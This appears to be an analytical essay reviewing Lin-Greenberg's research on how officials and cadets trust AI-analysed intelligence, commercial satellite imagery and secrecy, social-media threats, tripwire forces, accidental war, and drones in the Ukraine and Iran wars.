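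Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, report two survey experiments on US national security experts. In one, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. The abstract gives no figures, but Lin-Greenberg gave some in his talk at the War College, apparently from the same experiment. He said that 72% of the military and foreign affairs officers supported using force when human analysts had made the recommendation, but fewer than half did when AI had done the analysis.

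The difference is more than 22 percentage points, and it complicates the argument about speed. AI may deliver a warning in minutes, but if the people who receive it want a human to check it, they spend some of the saved time on deliberation, which could be good in a crisis.

Distrust of software could also be harmful, because the software is sometimes right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Distrust made people more cautious in the experiment, but it made the Vincennes crew less cautious.

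In the other experiment, the experts read about a rival's weapon that killed American troops by mistake. They thought the accident deserved retaliation more when the weapon was AI-enabled than when only human operators were involved. In 2020, Lin-Greenberg had asked what would happen if a rival blamed an attack on a flawed algorithm. This result suggests that the excuse would make matters worse. Perhaps people blame a government for giving the job to a machine, though the finding could also reflect a simple dislike of AI.

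This is compatible with the drone wargames, in which players were more forgiving when the lost aircraft had nobody on board. Those games involved the loss of a machine rather than deaths caused by one. A government could therefore show restraint after losing its own uncrewed aircraft and still retaliate harder when a rival's AI accidentally kills its soldiers.

Both experiments used American respondents, so they don't show whether trust differs between allied armies, as *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* predicted. The results may also be dated. The article came out in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most respondents would have had little direct experience of the kind of AI people now use every day.

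### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and colleagues ran a later test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some sources were described as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

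The researchers looked for two opposite mistakes. *Automation bias* is relying too much on a machine, and they measured it by whether people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's good advice. Their comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from a nine-country survey in 2022.

| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
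|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier AI rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice (share of easier AI rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer: AI / human adviser | 6.5% / 6.1% | 12.1% / 11.1% |
| Changed answer: well-tested / still in testing | 8.5% / 4.6% | 11.7% / 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested and hardly cared whether it was a machine. An army would want this, and the results suggest that the public polls Lin-Greenberg used in 2020 are a poor guide to how trained soldiers behave.

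One reason for the gap may be that the cadets were better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. West Point's training is a plausible explanation, but the study can't establish that because cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point.

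The aversion figures deserve less weight. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The reported total is 516, so it seems to include rounds where the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed. Keeping a correct answer isn't distrust, so the 44% figure probably overstates how often the cadets rejected good advice. The researchers also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

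The cadets may have responded differently from the experts who held back in 2022 because they are younger and have more training in AI. But the tasks also differed a great deal. The cadets were identifying aircraft in a classroom exercise, which didn't commit anyone to action, while the experts were deciding whether to use force.

Other recent work supports the second explanation. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College tested what makes military officers trust AI in strategic decisions and found that it was a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. In *AI for Military Support*, Schneier (August 2026) quoted another study, in which trust varied with people's predispositions, the stakes as they saw them and the information on the screen. If so, there is no single answer to whether officers trust AI, and the 2022 result may hold for grave decisions but not for routine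 ones.

### AI at war, and what allies have agreed

Armed forces have meanwhile gone ahead with using AI. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System grew out of the drone video project that Air Combat Command's chief had doubted in 2019. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps used it to do targeting work with 20 people, where a cell in the Iraq War had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used it to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and attacked thousands of targets in a short time. This bears out Lin-Greenberg's prediction that AI would speed up operations. An organisation can also rely on AI despite doubts expressed in a survey, especially when its procedures require people to do so.

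Lin-Greenberg had also asked how AI would affect stability between nuclear powers. Horowitz (2026) has since argued that this depends mainly on whether a state is confident that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state with that confidence is less likely to adopt AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed, while a state that lacks it may feel it has no time for people to decide.

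Governments have made some progress on common rules. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration on responsible military AI. It urges them to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits and avoid trusting them too much, which is part of what Lin-Greenberg called for in 2020. But the declaration covers how each country handles its own AI and doesn't commit any country to share raw data with allies. Lin-Greenberg saw the lack of such sharing as one of the main obstacles.

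Lin-Greenberg has since moved on to other subjects. His September 2025 CV lists no work with AI in its title after 2022, though it includes a June 2025 commentary on Ukraine's smart munitions for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. His published work on AI concerns the decisions people make about military AI, and nothing on the CV is about advanced AI escaping human control.

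## Satellites, public signals and accidental war

During the Cold War, the US government could refuse to admit that it had lost a drone over China or the Soviet Union, which helped contain the incident. Staying silent is harder when private companies can photograph the wreckage from space. Lin-Greenberg has studied this problem with the political scientist Theo Milonopoulos since at least 2019, when they shared a $1,000 research grant at Columbia.

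### Who decides when a secret comes out

The United States began using reconnaissance satellites in 1960, and for decades officials decided what the public would learn from them. Private firms started launching their own in the 1990s. Today's commercial satellites could together photograph every spot on Earth every few hours, according to a calculation by Igor Morić of Princeton University in Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. The sharpest satellites can pick out an object the size of a cutting board.

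In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) argue that private groups can now make the "disclosure decision", the choice to make a secret public. These groups can confirm what a government says or reveal something it has kept quiet. In survey experiments, commercial satellite images shifted public opinion and, depending on what they showed, strengthened or weakened the effect of government information. A president's warning about a rival's build-up might therefore be more persuasive if a private photograph showed crowded airfields, and less so if it showed empty ones.

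In a survey, though, the researcher can show people a satellite photograph and tell them what it means. Most people can't tell a missile silo from a grain store in such a photograph, so in a real crisis they depend on interpreters, who may disagree.

A real case came in the summer of 2021, when outside analysts found China's new missile silos. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists had earlier used footage from Chinese television to locate a missile training area, where inflatable domes like those over winter tennis courts covered new silos. The domes protected the silos from the desert weather and hid them from satellites, but were easy to recognise. Within a month, other researchers used them to find three more fields with room for 320 silos, more than double the number Russia operates, according to one of those researchers, writing for Carnegie Corporation of New York.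 Eveleth and Panda (2026) recall in *Why the Experts Missed China's Nuclear Expansion* that Decker Eveleth, another of the researchers who found the fields, was still in college.

US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, then all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter. That August, in Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos wrote that the command had probably known about the silos for a long time. They suggested two reasons for its silence. Washington may have wanted to hide what its own satellites could see, in which case the private analysts' discovery allowed it to discuss the silos without revealing that. Or it may have wanted to avoid public pressure for a harder line against Beijing. Both reasons are guesses about officials' thinking, and the article doesn't show that the photographs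 changed American policy.

They also connect satellites to escalation, drawing on the political scientist Austin Carson's idea that rivals sometimes make covert moves "backstage", where each government can see what the other is doing but the public can't. Neither government then has to answer to an angry public. Commercial imagery makes such moves harder to hide from the public.

The war in Ukraine showed more of the benefits of commercial satellite imagery. Days after the Russian invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked satellite companies for high-resolution images "in real time". In their 2022 Foreign Affairs article, *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos credited commercial imagery with building public support for Ukraine, informing its military operations and countering Russian misinformation. But they warned that others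 would use the same tools to watch American forces, and that Russia might eventually attack the satellite companies. A paper Lin-Greenberg has since co-written, on how commercial actors affect escalation, was under review in September 2025.

The first warning appears to have come true in the 2026 war with Iran. According to *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026), the Chinese company MizarVision reportedly published AI-enhanced images of US military assets in the Middle East, while the American company Planet Labs reportedly restricted access to some of its own. Secrecy now depends partly on what companies agree to withhold. A government may be able to persuade or compel a domestic firm, but it has much less influence over one in a rival country.

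As of September 2025, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos were still turning this research into a book, *The Transparency Tradeoff: International Politics in a World Without Secrets*. The subtitle goes further than their 2022 article, where they wrote that states still rely overwhelmingly on covert methods to gather intelligence.

### Threats on Twitter and token forces

Governments also send signals on purpose, and a threat or promise works only if the other side believes it. In *Cheap Tweets?*, Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024) tested whether people find a leader's threat less credible on social media than in an official statement. A tweet might seem less credible because it takes seconds to write, while a press release usually passes through several offices.

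In 2021, they presented 977 members of the American public with a fictional confrontation between the United States and Iran, along with a realistic copy of either a tweet or a White House statement from President Biden. Foreign policy experts in the United States, India and Singapore took the same survey. On a five-point credibility scale, the public gave the official statement 3.30 and the tweet 3.22, while the experts gave them 3.10 and 3.11. Capital letters and strings of exclamation marks made no difference either, Harris said in the MIT News article *In international relations, it's the message, not the medium*. A second scenario, set in 2026, attributed the messages to either Biden or Trump. People's politics affected which president they believed, but the medium still made little difference.

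Just over half of those who read a tweet later identified it as a White House press release. Harris thinks this may help explain the result, because people seem to regard tweets as another form of official presidential statement. It also means that many respondents missed the one difference the experiment was testing. The experts are the more useful sample because an official in a real crisis would know exactly where a threat had been published. However, none of the experts were recruited in Iran, the country receiving the threat.

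A threat can also affect a crisis in ways that don't depend on its credibility. An angry post may be no more believable than a press release but still stir up the leader's supporters, making it harder for the leader to back down. Harris and Lin-Greenberg's main measure doesn't capture that danger.

Lin-Greenberg and Brian Blankenship have studied promises to allies. A *tripwire force* is a small body of troops stationed on an ally's territory, too weak to stop an invasion. The economist Thomas Schelling explained that its purpose is to "die heroically, dramatically", so that its government can't stay out of the war. The US brigade in West Berlin was one during the Cold War.

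In their 2018 essay *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg argue that token forces now reassure allies less than people assume. An ally may doubt whether the United States will fight and whether it can win, and a token force helps only with the first doubt. It may not help even with that if the ally thinks a president like Trump would withdraw the troops in a crisis or shrug off their deaths. They proposed sending drones and ships with air defences instead, because a president has less reason to withdraw weapons that put few Americans at risk. They developed the argument about military capability in *Trivial Tripwires?* (2022), which led to a published exchange with critics in the journal *Security Studies*.

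Their evidence in 2018 came from former senior officials in the Baltic states, many of whom wanted American weapons that could counter Russian air power. A former Estonian defence official said that advanced weapons make tripwire forces more effective. But officials from small countries next to Russia have a reason to ask for more weapons, whatever they think of the troops. The former officials also said that American "skin in the game" reassured them, much as it had appealed to some players in the bomber wargame. Drones may be easier to keep in place, but sending them shows less willingness to suffer losses for an ally.

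Other researchers agree that tripwires are weak but draw different lessons. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) examines whether small forces deter attackers, rather than whether they reassure allies. It concludes that troops sent abroad should be numerous enough to shift the local balance of power on their own. *Visibility Vulnerability First Mover Incentives* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, adds that constant surveillance now lets an enemy find and strike a small force quickly. It recommends dispersed systems that are hard to detect, plus a limited human presence. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg proposed something similar but put less weight on keeping people there.

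### Can a war start by accident?

In *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Lin-Greenberg argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, because leaders decide at each step whether and how to respond, and they often look for a way out. He accepts that incidents can make a crisis worse. But he disagreed with the many analysts who feared in the summer of 2024 that an accident or misunderstanding would set off a larger war, after an Israeli assassination in Tehran, a Ukrainian incursion into Russia and aggressive Chinese interceptions in the South China Sea. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had warned of outcomes in the Middle East that "no one can predict and no one can fully control".

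His main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American leaders held back after Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane. He also cites two attacks from 2024 that did not lead to full-scale war at the time. In January, an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers with a drone, and in April, Iran attacked Israel with many drones and missiles.

He therefore advises leaders to choose carefully how, when and where to put pressure on a rival, to influence its behaviour without provoking a major response. They should keep a direct or indirect channel of communication open to reduce misinterpretation. They should also look for arrangements that let both sides claim success, since a leader who would look weak by stopping has a reason to continue.

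The essay acknowledges that scholars and officials have worried about false alarms, weapon malfunctions, officers acting without orders, and military preparations that leaders can't reverse. Lin-Greenberg writes that history has few examples of conflicts that began without policymakers' authorisation. The best reply is that a war can be authorised and still be an accident. If a warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a counterattack, the president would have authorised a war that started because of an error. The rarity of unauthorised wars is therefore little reason to worry less about false alarms.

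Some cases came close to accidental war. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. The 1962 shootdown supports both sides of the argument. Lin-Greenberg cites Kennedy's restraint as evidence, but Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission, which is what the other side fears.

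The rarity of accidental wars is also only limited evidence that the risk is low. If 30 dangerous errors each had a 5% chance of starting a war, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of them did (0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times). The lack of accidental wars could therefore be luck, and a single failure involving nuclear weapons could be catastrophic.

Lin-Greenberg is probably right about most crises between states with conventional weapons, where leaders usually have days to discover a mistake and can stop after a first exchange. His argument is weakest when leaders have only minutes. He worried about lost time in his 2020 article on AI. The advice in the 2024 essay is useful whichever side is right, because a channel to the enemy helps as much with an honest mistake as with a deliberate provocation.

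### Selling drones

Lin-Greenberg has also written about who should have drones. In 2016, he argued in Lawfare that a new international declaration on drone exports was unlikely to slow their spread. In April 2018, he argued in War on the Rocks that the Trump administration's looser rules for selling American drones abroad were good for national security. The two positions are consistent, because if other countries will sell drones anyway, the United States mostly loses customers and influence by refusing. In December 2022, he wrote in *The Dawn of Drone Diplomacy* that unmanned aircraft were upending both the arms trade and the balance of power.

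The history of Iran's Shahed-136 drone since then supports him on the spread of the technology. Horowitz and Kahn report in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (March 2026) that Russia produces its own version and has advertised a goal of up to 1,000 a day. The United States reverse-engineered the drone, a kind of copying that export rules do little to prevent, and fielded its version, called LUCAS, after only 18 months in the acquisition system.

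Lin-Greenberg's own theory still provides an objection to looser export rules. If drones make confrontations more frequent, selling them to more countries should produce more confrontations, and the seller has to hope these stay mild. The objection is weaker if the buyer would otherwise have bought drones from China or Turkey.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine and Iran

The drones in those early debates were mostly large, reusable aircraft. In June 2025, Lin-Greenberg wrote about Ukraine's smart munitions in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, under a headline that called them a warning about the future of warfare. A year later, he discussed cheap drones with the podcaster Derek Thompson, who began *A Surprising Theory About the Future of War* by noting that Russia and the United States had each attacked a weaker country expecting a quick victory, and that drones had helped to frustrate both.

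Lin-Greenberg said that cheap drones let weaker states and armed groups carry out precise strikes that once only great powers could manage. Commercial satellites also help, he said, by supplying the intelligence for choosing targets. He expects weaker actors to start some fights they would otherwise have avoided, because they now have a chance of destroying something valuable.

By Horowitz and Kahn's figures, a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a Shahed drone about $35,000, so a defender that fires one interceptor at each drone spends roughly 114 times as much as the attacker. This comparison leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects, and spending $4 million can make sense if it saves a radar that costs more. Running out of interceptors is the more serious problem. By March 2, 2026, within days of the start of the war, Iran had aimed 689 drones at the United Arab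 Emirates alone. Lockheed made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025.

Thompson also asked how the two wars differ. Lin-Greenberg said that in both, the weaker side uses fairly inexpensive drones much like cruise missiles, to attack radars, power plants and other infrastructure. But Ukraine and Russia also use very cheap drones at the front, where an operator wearing a headset sees through the drone's camera and hunts individual soldiers. He thinks this changes the psychology of fighting, since a soldier must fear a drone overhead at any moment as well as the enemy a few hundred metres away. As of June, he had seen little of this front-line use in the Iran war.

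Neither war directly tests remote-controlled restraint, which concerns crises short of war. What Lin-Greenberg told Thompson fits his claim that drones make confrontations more frequent. His claim that each confrontation stays milder is harder to apply to one-way attack drones, which are meant to be destroyed, so their owner does not have to decide how to respond to losing one. The outcome then depends on how the target reacts to the damage and deaths, and the absence of a pilot may have very little effect on that reaction. One drone attack early in the Iran war killed six American service members.

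The wars are a better test of his 2024 essay. As he would expect, both began when a government decided to attack, not by accident. But the essay had used Iran's clashes with the United States and Israel as examples of crises that stopped short of full-scale war, and less than two years later both countries were at war with Iran. The governments' restraint in 2024 was a poor guide to what they would do next.
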